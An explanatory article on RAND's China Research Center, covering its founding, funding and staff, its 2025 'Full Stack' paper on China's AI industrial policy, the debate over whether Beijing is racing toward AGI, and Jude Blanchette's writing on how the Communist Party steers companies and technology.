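# The RAND China Research Center and Jude Blanchette on China and AI

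## How the center was founded and what it is for

The RAND China Research Center is a group of researchers in the United States who study China's politics, economy and technology policy, including its policy on artificial intelligence (AI). RAND, a large nonprofit research organization, opened the center in December 2024 and hired Jude Blanchette, a specialist on the Chinese Communist Party, to run it. The center writes mainly for policymakers in Washington and allied capitals. It is one of several groups at RAND that publish on China and AI, so it can be hard to tell which group produced a given paper.

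### RAND's interest in China

RAND dates from 1948, has nearly 2,000 employees and calls itself nonpartisan. It takes work from governments, universities, foundations and companies. It also runs four federally funded research and development centers, which are in effect standing think tanks for parts of the US government. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told Schneider in *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* that the centers' four clients are the secretaries of defense, the Air Force, the Army and homeland security.

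Most of RAND's funding is public. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts its revenue for fiscal year 2025 at $469.7 million, excluding subcontracts and research that RAND started itself. The Army, the Air Force, the Pentagon's central offices and other national security agencies together paid $184.9 million of that, about 39 percent. Health and homeland security agencies were also large clients. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* reports that federal agencies supplied 92 percent of its US contract and grant revenue that year, up from 89 percent the year before.

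With clients like these, RAND became known for its work on China largely through military studies, such as the US–China Military Scorecard of 2015, which RAND counts among its main work on the region. RAND has also assessed the technology of US adversaries for the Defense Department since well before 2000, and much of that work now concerns China. RAND lists China's domestic and economic trends among its long-running subjects too, and an earlier body described in RAND's *Tang Institute for U.S.-China Relations* paid for studies of Chinese health insurance and of the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's program of overseas infrastructure. RAND therefore already had a range of work on China before it founded the new center, but its leadership thought it lacked depth.

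Matheny had made that case two years earlier, soon after taking over as president, in RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022). He recalled that during the Cold War RAND had built up a staff of economists, linguists and political scientists who knew the Soviet Union better than anyone else in the country. He said RAND now needed "that same level of technical depth" on China's political, military and economic plans. RAND makes the same comparison in its fundraising, where it asks for a "generational investment in understanding China".

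In RAND's ordinary work, a client brings a question and pays for the answer. Matheny told Schneider that RAND persuades the client to ask a better question perhaps a third of the time, but that the sponsor ultimately owns the question and RAND owns the results. Open-ended research depends on foundations and a few unusually ambitious government offices. An army has much more reason to commission a study of Chinese missiles than to pay for years of reading Party documents, which is probably why the center relies on gifts.

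### The announcement of December 2024

RAND announced the center on December 5, 2024, in a press release titled *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research*. The center's mandate covers China's internal politics and decisionmaking, its domestic social, economic, demographic and environmental problems, and "nonmilitary aspects of competition" such as diplomacy and investment in science and technology.

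AI falls under science and technology in that list, though it is not named. It also falls under decisionmaking, since what Beijing does about AI depends on who in the Party-state decides and what they want from it. The word "nonmilitary" excludes studies of how the Chinese armed forces might use AI, which other parts of RAND carry out.

Matheny justified the center by saying that competition with China was intensifying and that policymakers in the United States and allied countries needed comprehensive, objective analysis of the country. Matheny also singled out Blanchette's knowledge of "the inner workings of China's politics". This press-release language would fit almost any China program in Washington. The comparison with Soviet studies is more informative about what RAND had in mind, because it implies a permanent staff of specialists who read Chinese and have the patience to work through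 primary sources.

RAND put the center in Global and Emerging Risks, then a new research division. The division covers advanced AI, biological threats, climate change and strategic competition between states. Blanchette's China specialists share it with two AI centers, the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology and the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, as well as a center on US grand strategy, a forecasting initiative and a center on long-range policy.

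RAND's China research continued to cut across its divisions after December 2024, rather than all moving into a single unit. Matheny had described China to Schneider in those terms about a year into the job.

### Why Blanchette

Blanchette's career explains the appointment fairly well. After a post at the University of California, San Diego, Blanchette went to Beijing for the Conference Board, a business research association. The job was to research how the Communist Party works and what that means for foreign companies and investors, according to The Conference Board's *Jude Blanchette*. Blanchette then held the Freeman Chair, a position for research on China, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, from 2019 to 2024.

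Blanchette's book, *China's New Red Guards*, which ChinaFile listed in May 2019, is about the return of radical politics in China and the people there who want to rehabilitate Mao Zedong. Blanchette's degrees are in economics and modern Chinese studies. This background includes no technical training in AI, and RAND did not hire Blanchette for technical AI expertise. Blanchette came to AI through studying the Chinese Communist Party, which is also the starting point for the arguments about Beijing's AI policy for which Blanchette is now known.

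Outside RAND, Blanchette is a senior advisor to a private consultancy, according to Macro Advisory Partners' *Jude Blanchette*. Such arrangements are common among think-tank scholars, but readers of Blanchette's work on China and business should know about this commercial tie. RAND says it screens its studies for conflicts of interest.

### Staff, money and subjects

RAND's page on the division names only the directors of its centers, so this information about Blanchette's deputies comes from other sources. Gerard DiPippo, an economist who spent 11 years in US intelligence, was an associate director but has left for Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy. The speaker list for a 2025 conference held by ORCA, a research group in New Delhi, names Jennifer Staats as associate director. ORCA's *Dr. Jennifer Staats* lists her earlier posts as head of East Asia and Pacific programs at the US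 Institute of Peace and a director on the National Security Council staff. Their experience in economic intelligence and diplomacy matches the center's nonmilitary mandate.

The clearest statement of the center's funding is in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study the center published in June 2026. It credits a gift from the philanthropist Michael Tang, gifts from other RAND supporters, and income from RAND's operations, and includes RAND's standard assurance that donors have no influence over findings. Neither the study nor the founding announcement gives the size of Tang's gift. RAND lists the Tang Family Foundation among donors of at least $100,000 in fiscal 2025, which gives only a minimum.

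Audited contributions to RAND as a whole rose from $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025, the year the center opened. Donors had attached conditions to about three-quarters of the 2025 total. That total counts firm pledges as soon as donors make them, so it overstates what RAND could spend that year. RAND's statement of revenue and expenses has no separate line for the center.

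RAND's *International Chairs* distinguishes two chairs with similar names. Blanchette holds the Tang Chair in China Research, which comes with the directorship of the center. Jennifer Bouey holds the Tang Chair in China Policy Studies, which concentrates on education and health. Her chair originated in a donation from the Cyrus and Michael Tang Foundation that also paid for the older Tang Institute.

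The center studies AI alongside other subjects, including fertility policy and global health. Even its work on technology policy varies in how much it focuses on AI. *Full Stack*, a June 2025 paper by Chan, Smith and colleagues, is entirely about China's industrial policy for AI, meaning what the government does to build up the industry through funding, procurement, infrastructure or rules. The 2026 study by DiPippo and colleagues covers Chinese industrial policy as a whole and sorts it into 18 instruments. It treats AI as one of several fast-moving fields, along with electric vehicles, biotechnology and drones, that Beijing leaves largely to private firms while steering them politically.

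### Telling the center's papers from those of other RAND groups

At least three groups in the same RAND division publish papers on China and AI, and their subjects overlap heavily. Export controls, the US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, are one example. Whether they are holding back Chinese AI companies depends partly on compute (the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models), partly on how Beijing responds, and partly on what a lead in AI would be worth to either country. A technical group, a China group and a strategy group could each write a paper on that question, so the title alone is a poor guide to which group wrote it.

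Authors' names are not a reliable guide to which RAND group produced a paper. Matheny explained to Schneider that RAND's departments hire and mentor researchers, its divisions run the projects, and people move freely between projects. Someone who leads one team may be a junior member of the next. An economist can therefore write for Blanchette's center and later for another group.

A page near the front of each publication, headed "About This Report" or "About This Paper", is the reliable guide to which center did the work and who funded it. Below a summary of the study, the page has a short passage under the center's name, followed by a note on funding. In the 2026 industrial policy study, the page lists the China Research Center as the center and Michael Tang as the donor.

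*The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) covers China and AI using Chinese-language sources, but it comes from the Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence rather than Blanchette's group. Its funding note also lists different donors, among them Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Coefficient Giving. Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals with ties to the Chinese military. They found that Chinese military writers are keenly interested in using AI to speed up "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The same writers had little to say about AI systems acting outside human control or making a crisis escalate. Wang and colleagues caution that journal articles may not reflect what the armed forces actually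 do.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Joel Predd and his RAND colleague Mitre, defines it slightly differently, as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks". The center Predd directs studies how such systems would affect national security and relations between states, with China as one case among others. It has also run hundreds of simulations for officials and executives, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Blanchette's center starts with China and studies AI as one of the things the Chinese government cares about.

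Older papers credit centers by names that RAND no longer uses. In September 2025 the AGI group was still an initiative inside the Technology and Security Policy Center, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection RAND made with the University of Pennsylvania, lists it that way. RAND has since folded the Technology and Security Policy Center into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which according to RAND also builds on the Meselson Center, another of the division's original groups. A paper from 2024 or 2025 that credits the Technology and Security Policy Center is therefore not the work of the China Research Center, even if it discusses China at length.

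Kyle Chan, the lead author of *Full Stack*, told newsletter readers that the paper was "a product of RAND's new China Research Center". It has the same RAND catalogue number, A4012, as the 2026 industrial policy study. Blanchette, the center's director, did not co-write either work, so it would be wrong to quote the findings of Chan, DiPippo and their co-authors as his own opinions.

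## The center's research on Chinese AI policy and technology competition

The center's main work on AI is *Full Stack: China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI*, which RAND published on June 26, 2025. Kyle Chan wrote it with Gregory Smith, Jimmy Goodrich, Gerard DiPippo and Konstantin Pilz. Chan was then a postdoctoral researcher in sociology at Princeton and an adjunct at RAND, according to CSIS's *China's AI Industrial Policy with Kyle Chan*. He has since moved to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

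The "stack" in the title is everything an AI product depends on, from chips and data centers to trained models and the applications people use. Chan and colleagues examine how Beijing supports this industry and whether that support will work. They expect state support, despite some waste, to speed up already rapid progress, and they think China will probably remain "at least a close second" to the United States. They credit private technology firms with most of the growth so far.

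RAND published the paper in its Expert Insights series, which is for perspectives on timely policy issues. The paper's verdict is best read as informed judgment. It is hard to know how much difference state help made because nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without it.

### What the state does at each layer

Chips are the weakest layer. Under export controls, Chinese developers can't freely buy the best chips and Chinese factories struggle to produce substitutes. In response, Beijing is paying for a domestic supply chain that sanctions can't cut off. Much of the money comes through government-backed investment funds called guidance funds. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the capital committed to these funds over two decades at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), and says nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related firms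 between 2000 and 2023.

In their 2026 study for the center, DiPippo and colleagues found that corruption, short time horizons and geographic restrictions had weakened the local funds. They doubt that tighter supervision will fix this, because the incentives behind these problems are built into the funds. Chan and colleagues think the chip shortage will be hard to overcome even with massive state support. The shortage forces companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions. For example, an engineering team that spends months adapting its software to a Chinese chip cannot spend those months on its next model.

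China's central compute project is a national network meant to pool data centers. The country's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, launched the wider infrastructure program in 2021, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. The plan includes processing more data in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper, so a developer on the crowded east coast could send work to idle machines there.

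In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) reports official data putting China's AI compute at 788 exaflops in June 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), with a forecast of 2,782 by 2028. Tao also cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 percent.

China's usable share may be smaller still. Chan (2025) noted in *China's AI industrial policy*, a newsletter summary, that poorly built data centers had hurt the network. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes local governments competing to build data centers, speculators joining in, and many of the centers standing idle.

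That article is also useful for checking claims about energy, such as Elon Musk's suggestion that abundant power alone could win the AI race for China. China can add generating capacity quickly, and *Full Stack* counts this among the areas where state support can help most. But cheap electricity can't make up for missing chips or make badly connected data centers work as one system.

The state develops AI talent largely through laboratories that local governments set up, such as the Shanghai AI Lab. Chan says these labs do basic research, write industry standards and train people. Start-ups can then hire researchers trained at the labs and build on the labs' research. *Full Stack* still treats talent shortages as a problem for Beijing to solve, while MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* emphasizes China's large existing talent pool. Both could be true if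 the shortages are in particular specialties.

Private firms dominate model development, where the government contributes mainly by encouraging open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When OpenAI cut off access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers turned to open systems, mostly Meta's at the time, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025). Chinese companies have since released strong open models of their own. Chan argues that openness helps them catch up with American platforms because outside developers adopt the models and build tools around them. MERICS also sees a weakness in this, since China's progress has long depended on taking part in a global open-source community that it does not control.

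Beijing hopes to see an economic return from AI applications. Chan says policymakers particularly favor "hard tech" such as robotics and industrial automation. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the AI+ plan for spreading AI through the economy. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, predicts that the plan will miss that 2030 target. Chan and colleagues were more optimistic two months earlier, pointing to fast adoption in electric vehicles, robotics, health care and biotechnology.

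### From Beijing's aim to a start-up's bill

Compute vouchers show how China's national AI policy reaches individual companies. The Chinese government wants more firms to build AI, but renting chips is expensive for a young company. A start-up can redeem a voucher for time in a data center, where it can train a model or run one for customers. National authorities encouraged vouchers after a meeting in December 2023, and cities including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen began issuing them. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) puts their typical value at $140,000 to $200,000. Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered to cover up to 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

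If one chip rents for $2 an hour, $200,000 pays for 100,000 chip-hours, or about 140 chips running nonstop for a month. That would really help a small company adapt an existing model, but it isn't enough to train a leading one.

Vouchers also can't correct mistakes about where the chips went. Chan and colleagues single out the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies as an example of waste in Beijing's policy. If a local government puts scarce chips into a center that few developers want to use, a better company elsewhere goes without them. This would mostly waste money in a country with plenty of chips, but under export controls it also slows research.

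### Productivity or AGI

The most disputed claim in *Full Stack* is about Beijing's goals for AI. In Chan's account, Chinese policymakers want an AI industry that can withstand sanctions and raise productivity in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Chan told newsletter readers that policymakers are not focused on "winning the race to AGI", although some companies are, including DeepSeek.

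The difference matters for US policy. A government that expected the first country with AGI to gain permanent dominance would have reason to concentrate its best chips in one project and treat any delay as dangerous, while one seeking productivity gains would spread its chips more widely and could accept being slightly behind.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, provides much of the evidence for Chan's reading. It says the AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which mattered because people used them widely. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which makes it less dramatic than the English term. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize compute, which the article describes as necessary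 for any serious state-led AGI project of the kind Silicon Valley imagines.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, disagrees. It traces AGI initiatives in Beijing and several provinces back to 2020 and argues that the AI+ plan wrote "AGI-linked targets" into national goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In its view, Chinese leaders see frontier research and wide adoption as supporting each other. Research would give the state its own AGI, and adoption would bring commercial value and political legitimacy. A government could therefore talk mostly about using AI in factories while still pursuing AGI.

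The two accounts of the AI+ plan conflict less than they seem to. Transformer reports that the plan does not use the term "AGI", while Jamestown counts targets for advanced models as AGI policy whether or not the term appears. Jamestown's broader point is strong, because adoption and frontier research share talent, suppliers and customers.

But they also share chips, and China doesn't have enough. How Beijing divides them is better evidence of its priorities than the wording of a plan, and so far the absence of a central push supports Chan's view. This supports the fairly limited conclusion that the Chinese government is not running a single crash program for AGI. Beijing may still care about the frontier, and a Chinese company could still get there first. If DeepSeek built AGI, Washington would have to deal with the result whatever the Party had intended.

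### How the paper has held up in 2026

Chan repeated the argument on April 16, 2026, at a House committee hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Speaking as a Brookings fellow, not for RAND, Chan testified that Chinese policymakers still aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). The testimony shows that Chan's position had not changed after ten months of new models, but it is not an independent check on the 2025 paper.

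China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which the legislature adopted in March 2026, is a better test of the paper, and most of it fits. The head of the planning agency forecast that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, a goal for economic output, according to The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*. DiPippo and colleagues note that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" on core technologies, including chips. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the consultant Kendra Schaefer reads the plan as an effort to get more out of China's existing hardware through national scheduling of compute, closer oversight of local governments and wider use of cloud services by business. Those are sensible responses to the chip shortage and idle data centers that Chan and colleagues described.

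The plan does mention AGI, promising to "explore development paths". Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that Beijing has not committed to an approach. That seems right, but the lack of a commitment is also a reason to keep checking Beijing's position, since AGI is now in its main economic plan.

Government funding has become tighter than *Full Stack* might suggest. DiPippo and colleagues found that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement had leveled off or fallen since peaking around 2022. Their figures cover industrial policy in general, so AI may have done better than average. Beijing increasingly tells banks, state companies and other institutions to support its priorities, which moves the cost off the public budget. DiPippo and colleagues leave open whether this is more efficient or just creates unfunded obligations. This approach also rewards firms for looking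 politically useful, which could steer money away from the best AI companies.

The paper's forecast of a close second place looks accurate so far. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes several organizations in both countries as competing near the edge of what AI can do. The Strategist still puts the United States ahead in frontier research and the most advanced models. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a June 2026 podcast episode with Chan, places the United States ahead in agentic models, which carry out tasks on their own, and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots.

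Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that Chinese models would draw level with American ones within the year, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would matter more. Heim worked at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, not Blanchette's center. If the United States still leads in the most advanced models, the forecast of parity was too early. The distinction between model quality and chip supply is still useful, because two countries can have similar models while one of them has the chips to run far more copies.

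Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. If he is right, Chinese firms would lose some of the outside adoption that Chan considers central to their strategy, and foreigners would find the gap harder to measure. US policy on chip controls is unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with Beijing over the controls and enforcing them firmly, and expects a policy between the two. *Full Stack* treats the controls as one of the main limits on Chinese AI, so looser controls would weaken that part of its analysis.

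### AI exports, open models and policing

The center covers technology abroad mostly in its 2026 industrial policy study. DiPippo and colleagues argue that the Belt and Road Initiative now creates foreign demand for Chinese technology and ties partner countries to Chinese equipment and standards. A government that builds its networks with Chinese suppliers will find it expensive to switch later. AI is only one part of this analysis, which covers technology generally.

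RAND's data on AI exports is older than the center. *China's AI Exports* (2023) introduces a database that RAND researchers built with AidData, a research group that tracks development finance. They had to assemble the data themselves because Beijing does not take part in international aid-reporting systems. AidData's *China's AI Exports Database (CAIED)* (2023) lists 155 projects in 65 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2017, all with funding from Chinese official institutions. Jennifer Bouey, who holds RAND's other Tang chair, led the project. According to the Georgetown School of Health, it grew out of her research on Chinese digital health projects in Africa.

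The database is useful for studying how Beijing paid for early AI projects overseas. It leaves out ordinary commercial sales and ends years before Chinese companies began releasing large language models. Data of this kind also would not include downloads of Chinese models by individual users abroad.

*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) deals with that newer form of influence. Daniels and Dohmen note that both governments' AI plans now call for open models, a change of direction for the United States. They want Washington to give open models more support, adjust its export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licenses, so that developers abroad have good American models to choose from. RAND published the paper in March 2026, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also lists it.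 It is safest to credit the paper to Daniels, Dohmen and RAND, not to the China Research Center.

In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND report from November 30, 2026, Mei (2026) examines how Chinese security agencies hope to use AI in policing to protect the Party's rule, and warns that it may create new vulnerabilities. Beijing wants AI to strengthen internal security as well as productivity.

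### The charge that RAND helped sell an AI race

Transformer's article is mainly about technology companies that used fear of China to win contracts and resist regulation. It also lists RAND among the organizations that "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking, at a time when officials were coming to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. It names Jason Matheny, now RAND's president, among the people behind the October 2022 export controls. It also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited a RAND draft for the idea that allied democracies should build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips.

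The article notes that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded RAND, and discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder. It quotes no reply from RAND.

There is reasonable evidence that people connected to RAND influenced policy, though much of it concerns careers and funding. The evidence that RAND as an institution promoted a race to AGI is weaker. Someone can support export controls without believing in a race, for example to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. Most of the Biden-era events that Transformer describes also happened before the China Research Center opened in December 2024.

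In *Full Stack*, Chan and colleagues deny the race story's main claim, that Chinese policymakers are trying to reach AGI first. Transformer quotes Chan's later work, from Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, to support its own case. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center also raised doubts. Its paper *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the United States is preparing for a sprint to AGI when it faces a marathon to spread AI through the economy.

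None of this settles what RAND's people told officials in 2022, three years before the 2025 paper. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, a 2026 explainer on the Chinese model Kimi K3, Chan called AI "a contest between nations over global power and influence". Chan has objected to the idea that AGI is the finish line for Beijing, but one can share that objection and still think the two countries are competing hard.

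## Blanchette's account of how Beijing approaches AI

Jude Blanchette's public work is mostly about the Chinese Communist Party and how it runs the economy, with little about AI. In the essays and interviews below, which date from 2020 to 2026, the most detailed discussion of AI is a single paragraph comparing the American and Chinese AI industries, with little about what Beijing wants. Readers mostly have to infer his view of Chinese AI policy from his broader arguments about the Party.

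### How the Party steers companies

Blanchette (2020) argued in *From "China Inc." to "CCP Inc."* that outsiders had an outdated picture of Chinese state capitalism. He wrote the essay at CSIS that December, and it covers the economy but not AI. In the older "China Inc." picture, state-owned giants took instructions from planners in Beijing. Skeptics had pointed out since at least 2005 that Chinese agencies and companies often worked against each other, and some concluded that the system was not much of a threat. Blanchette replied that Beijing knew about these flaws and had been working on them since the 2008 financial crisis.

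Blanchette called the result of that effort "CCP Inc.", a loose ecosystem of state-owned, private and mixed companies. The Party influences them partly through money. The agency that oversees state-owned companies can pass its instructions to state investment companies, which carry them out as shareholders or through company boards. Government guidance funds also invest in favored industries. Officials seem to accept that most of these investments will fail, as long as enough succeed.

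The Party also works from inside companies. In 2017 it changed its constitution so that Party committees in state-owned firms would "discuss and decide on major issues". It has pushed for more oversight of private firms too, including Alibaba and Tencent, though Blanchette says this has been uneven.

Blanchette uses the state shipping company COSCO to show what such a network can do. In 2017, the oversight agency had nine other state companies put more than $1 billion into COSCO so it could buy 20 ships. Most of COSCO's foreign competitors can't raise money that way.

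In Blanchette's account, many companies pursue their own goals, some of which clash with Beijing's. But he argues that outsiders cannot say precisely "where CCP influence ends and where firm autonomy begins".

He returned to the subject in October 2021 in the introduction to a volume by Kennedy and Blanchette (2021), writing that calling China "state capitalist" does little to explain how its economy works. CSIS's *CCP Inc.* series then applied the idea to particular countries. Blanchette co-wrote the study of Greece's energy sector, but Barry Naughton and Briana Boland wrote the series' closing report of January 2023.

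The argument seems to apply well to AI, although this is an inference. If Blanchette is right, asking whether a developer such as DeepSeek is "really" private isn't very informative, because a private company can choose its own research and still take state money, host a Party committee and do what Beijing asks when it matters.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a powerful model, in July 2026, at the same time as the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. The introduction to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of short comments by specialists, describes the launch as "seemingly coordinated" with the event. Moonshot had an obvious commercial reason to launch while the industry was watching, and Beijing had a reason to want an impressive Chinese model that week, so an outsider can't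 tell from the date alone whose decision it was.

### The 2025 essay on Chinese weakness

Blanchette and Ryan Hass of Brookings published *Know Your Rival, Know Yourself* in Foreign Affairs on January 7, 2025, a month after RAND announced Blanchette's appointment. The article covers the overall balance of power between the United States and China and includes a paragraph on AI.

Blanchette and Hass argue that Americans tend to overestimate their rivals. In the late 1950s, for example, US officials believed in a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out to be mostly imaginary. This tendency exists partly because democracies argue about their problems in public while autocracies hide theirs.

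Blanchette and Hass think China's hidden problems include a property crash, heavy debt and an aging population. They also blame Xi's "holistic national security concept", under which concerns about regime security guide economic decisions. Beijing's sudden crackdown on technology companies in 2021 wiped out billions of dollars in value, and entrepreneurs no longer know what to expect. In their view, Xi is gaining control now but weakening the dynamism that made China rich.

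Jonathan Czin, also of Brookings, interprets Xi's tightening differently. In Sinica Podcast's *The View from Behind Xi Jinping's Desk, with Jonathan Czin* (2025), he argues that Xi's most illiberal reforms are attempts to fix problems that China's success created. He rejects the picture of Xi as a brittle autocrat presiding over imminent collapse. Blanchette and Hass don't predict a collapse either, but they call Chinese policymaking "brittle, reactive, and prone to missteps".

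They also explain how China can beat the United States in particular fields despite these problems. It concentrates enormous resources on a few goals and tolerates enormous waste. It usually takes the lead where Americans have invested too little, as in 5G mobile networks.

Blanchette and Hass present AI as an American strength in the essay. They report that in 2023 US companies developed 61 significant AI models, while Chinese companies developed 15. US investors put nearly nine times as much capital into AI as Chinese investors did, and the United States produced 897 AI start-ups to China's 122. They attribute this lead to a decentralized, market-driven approach that China, "as it is currently governed, cannot emulate", along with flexible regulation, cooperation between companies and universities, and the ability to attract talent.

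These numbers were a poor guide to how fast China would catch up. They describe 2023, and the essay came out just as DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 were changing opinions about Chinese AI. By August 2026, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Kynge, 2026) was describing Chinese models as catching up to their American rivals. A few very good companies can bring a country close to the frontier, even without hundreds of start-ups.

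Still, the United States has kept its lead in the most advanced models, so Blanchette and Hass were right that it was ahead. Their 5G argument implies this, since Americans invest heavily in AI. They don't mention chips in their paragraph on AI, though chips are now probably the best reason to expect the American lead to last.

Blanchette and Hass's claim about China's system of government is more doubtful. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argues that Xi wants the state to provide organization and resources but accepts that the market has to deliver the breakthroughs. If Loke is right, Beijing has already left much of AI development to competing companies, and the contrast with the United States is smaller than Blanchette and Hass suggest.

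Loke seems closer to the truth about AI models, where private Chinese companies have done most of the work. But the 2021 crackdown shows that Beijing can quickly take away these companies' freedom, and a company planning a large investment has to allow for that.

Another objection concerns how the essay measures AI. Scobell and He (2026) criticize analysts who exaggerate, play down or "right-size" the China threat for studying China's capabilities and neglecting its intentions. Blanchette and Hass's essay is subtitled "Rightsizing the China Challenge", and its AI paragraph covers only capabilities. An article in American Affairs similarly argues that Americans judge the AI race by frontier benchmarks, data-center construction and timelines to AGI, and rarely by what the Chinese emphasize. This is a fair criticism of the AI paragraph but not of Blanchette's work as a whole, much of which is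 about what the Party wants.

Blanchette and Hass discussed their essay again on March 27, 2025, in the Foreign Affairs interview *Where Is the U.S.-China Relationship Headed?* The listed topics, which do not include AI, are Beijing's assessment of American power, a possible "grand bargain" between Trump and Xi, and the danger of believing too readily in American decline.

### The 2026 interview

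The best source for Blanchette's recent views is a podcast, Trivium China's *Jude Blanchette on How China Views "The Rupture" in Global Politics* (2026). Blanchette mentions that Trump's State of the Union address was "last night", which dates the interview to late February 2026. The interview is about world politics and the Party, with some general discussion of technology.

In the first part of the episode, Trivium's Dinny McMahon explains that Beijing still considers investment in robots and AI very important. Blanchette joins only in the second part, so those remarks aren't his. The host, Andrew Polk, is a former colleague who co-wrote the Greek energy study with Blanchette, so the conversation is friendly, though Polk challenges him on one important point.

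Blanchette includes AI among the causes of what the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, calls "the rupture", the breakdown of the old international order. He says people's views of how disruptive AI could be have changed greatly since ChatGPT. This is a general remark and doesn't explain Beijing's policy.

Blanchette says the Party's leaders always feel that disaster is close, so they watch for changes that could threaten them or give them more power. He told Trivium China that Xi noticed early how much emerging technologies would matter, and that these technologies gave China a strategic opportunity to get ahead because the West did not yet dominate them.

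The same fear makes the Party cautious. Blanchette calls Beijing "small-c conservative", meaning that if the current situation benefits China, its leaders will usually stick with it, even when a change might offer more. Polk objected that most governments of large countries behave this way. Blanchette partly agreed and conceded that China under Mao had hardly been cautious. But he pointed out that Trump has moved the United States' own huge bureaucracy to do some remarkable things. Blanchette thinks the Party's focus on its own survival explains some of its caution.

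Polk also asked how Xi could be good at spotting trends if, as people often say, he gets bad information. Blanchette answered that Xi has an "imperfect but broadly realistic picture" of China, but said he expects decisions to get worse as Xi fills the system with people who share his outlook. This is milder than the warning in his essay with Hass that Xi's concentration of power could leave policymakers out of touch with realities at home. Both views can be right if Xi sees problems coming but has fewer people around him who will argue about the solution.

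Blanchette believes that recent events have convinced Chinese leaders they were right to pursue self-reliance. In 2025 China used its own export controls as a weapon against the United States, and he expects it to keep them ready.

These views suggest that Beijing would support AI early, want to build it with Chinese parts, and worry about anything it might not be able to control. Beijing would probably keep its domestic chip program even if Washington offered to sell it better chips, and a sudden all-out bet on AGI would be out of character. These are all inferences. Blanchette mentions neither DeepSeek nor AGI in the 2025 essay or the 2026 interview.

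### Comparison with what Xi has said

In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership. He called for concentrated work on high-end chips and basic software to make China's AI systems independent and controllable. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that this was a direct response to the danger of falling behind and to US technology policy. Xi's call also closely fits Blanchette's account of self-reliance.

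China's record on noticing new technology early is more mixed. Its leaders can see early that AI matters but be slower to see which kind will matter most. China published a national AI plan in 2017 and the Politburo held its first AI session in 2018, years before ChatGPT. But Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET told DigiChina that the official account of the 2025 session mentioned neither large language models nor AI agents. The invited expert was an older-style specialist in computer vision. Toner warns against reading too much into one document, especially as Chinese agencies were already regulating generative AI.

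Xi's warnings about risk have become stronger. In the 2025 session he spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. On July 8, 2026, he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). At the Shanghai conference later that month, he referred to "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing for DigiChina, calls this his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI.

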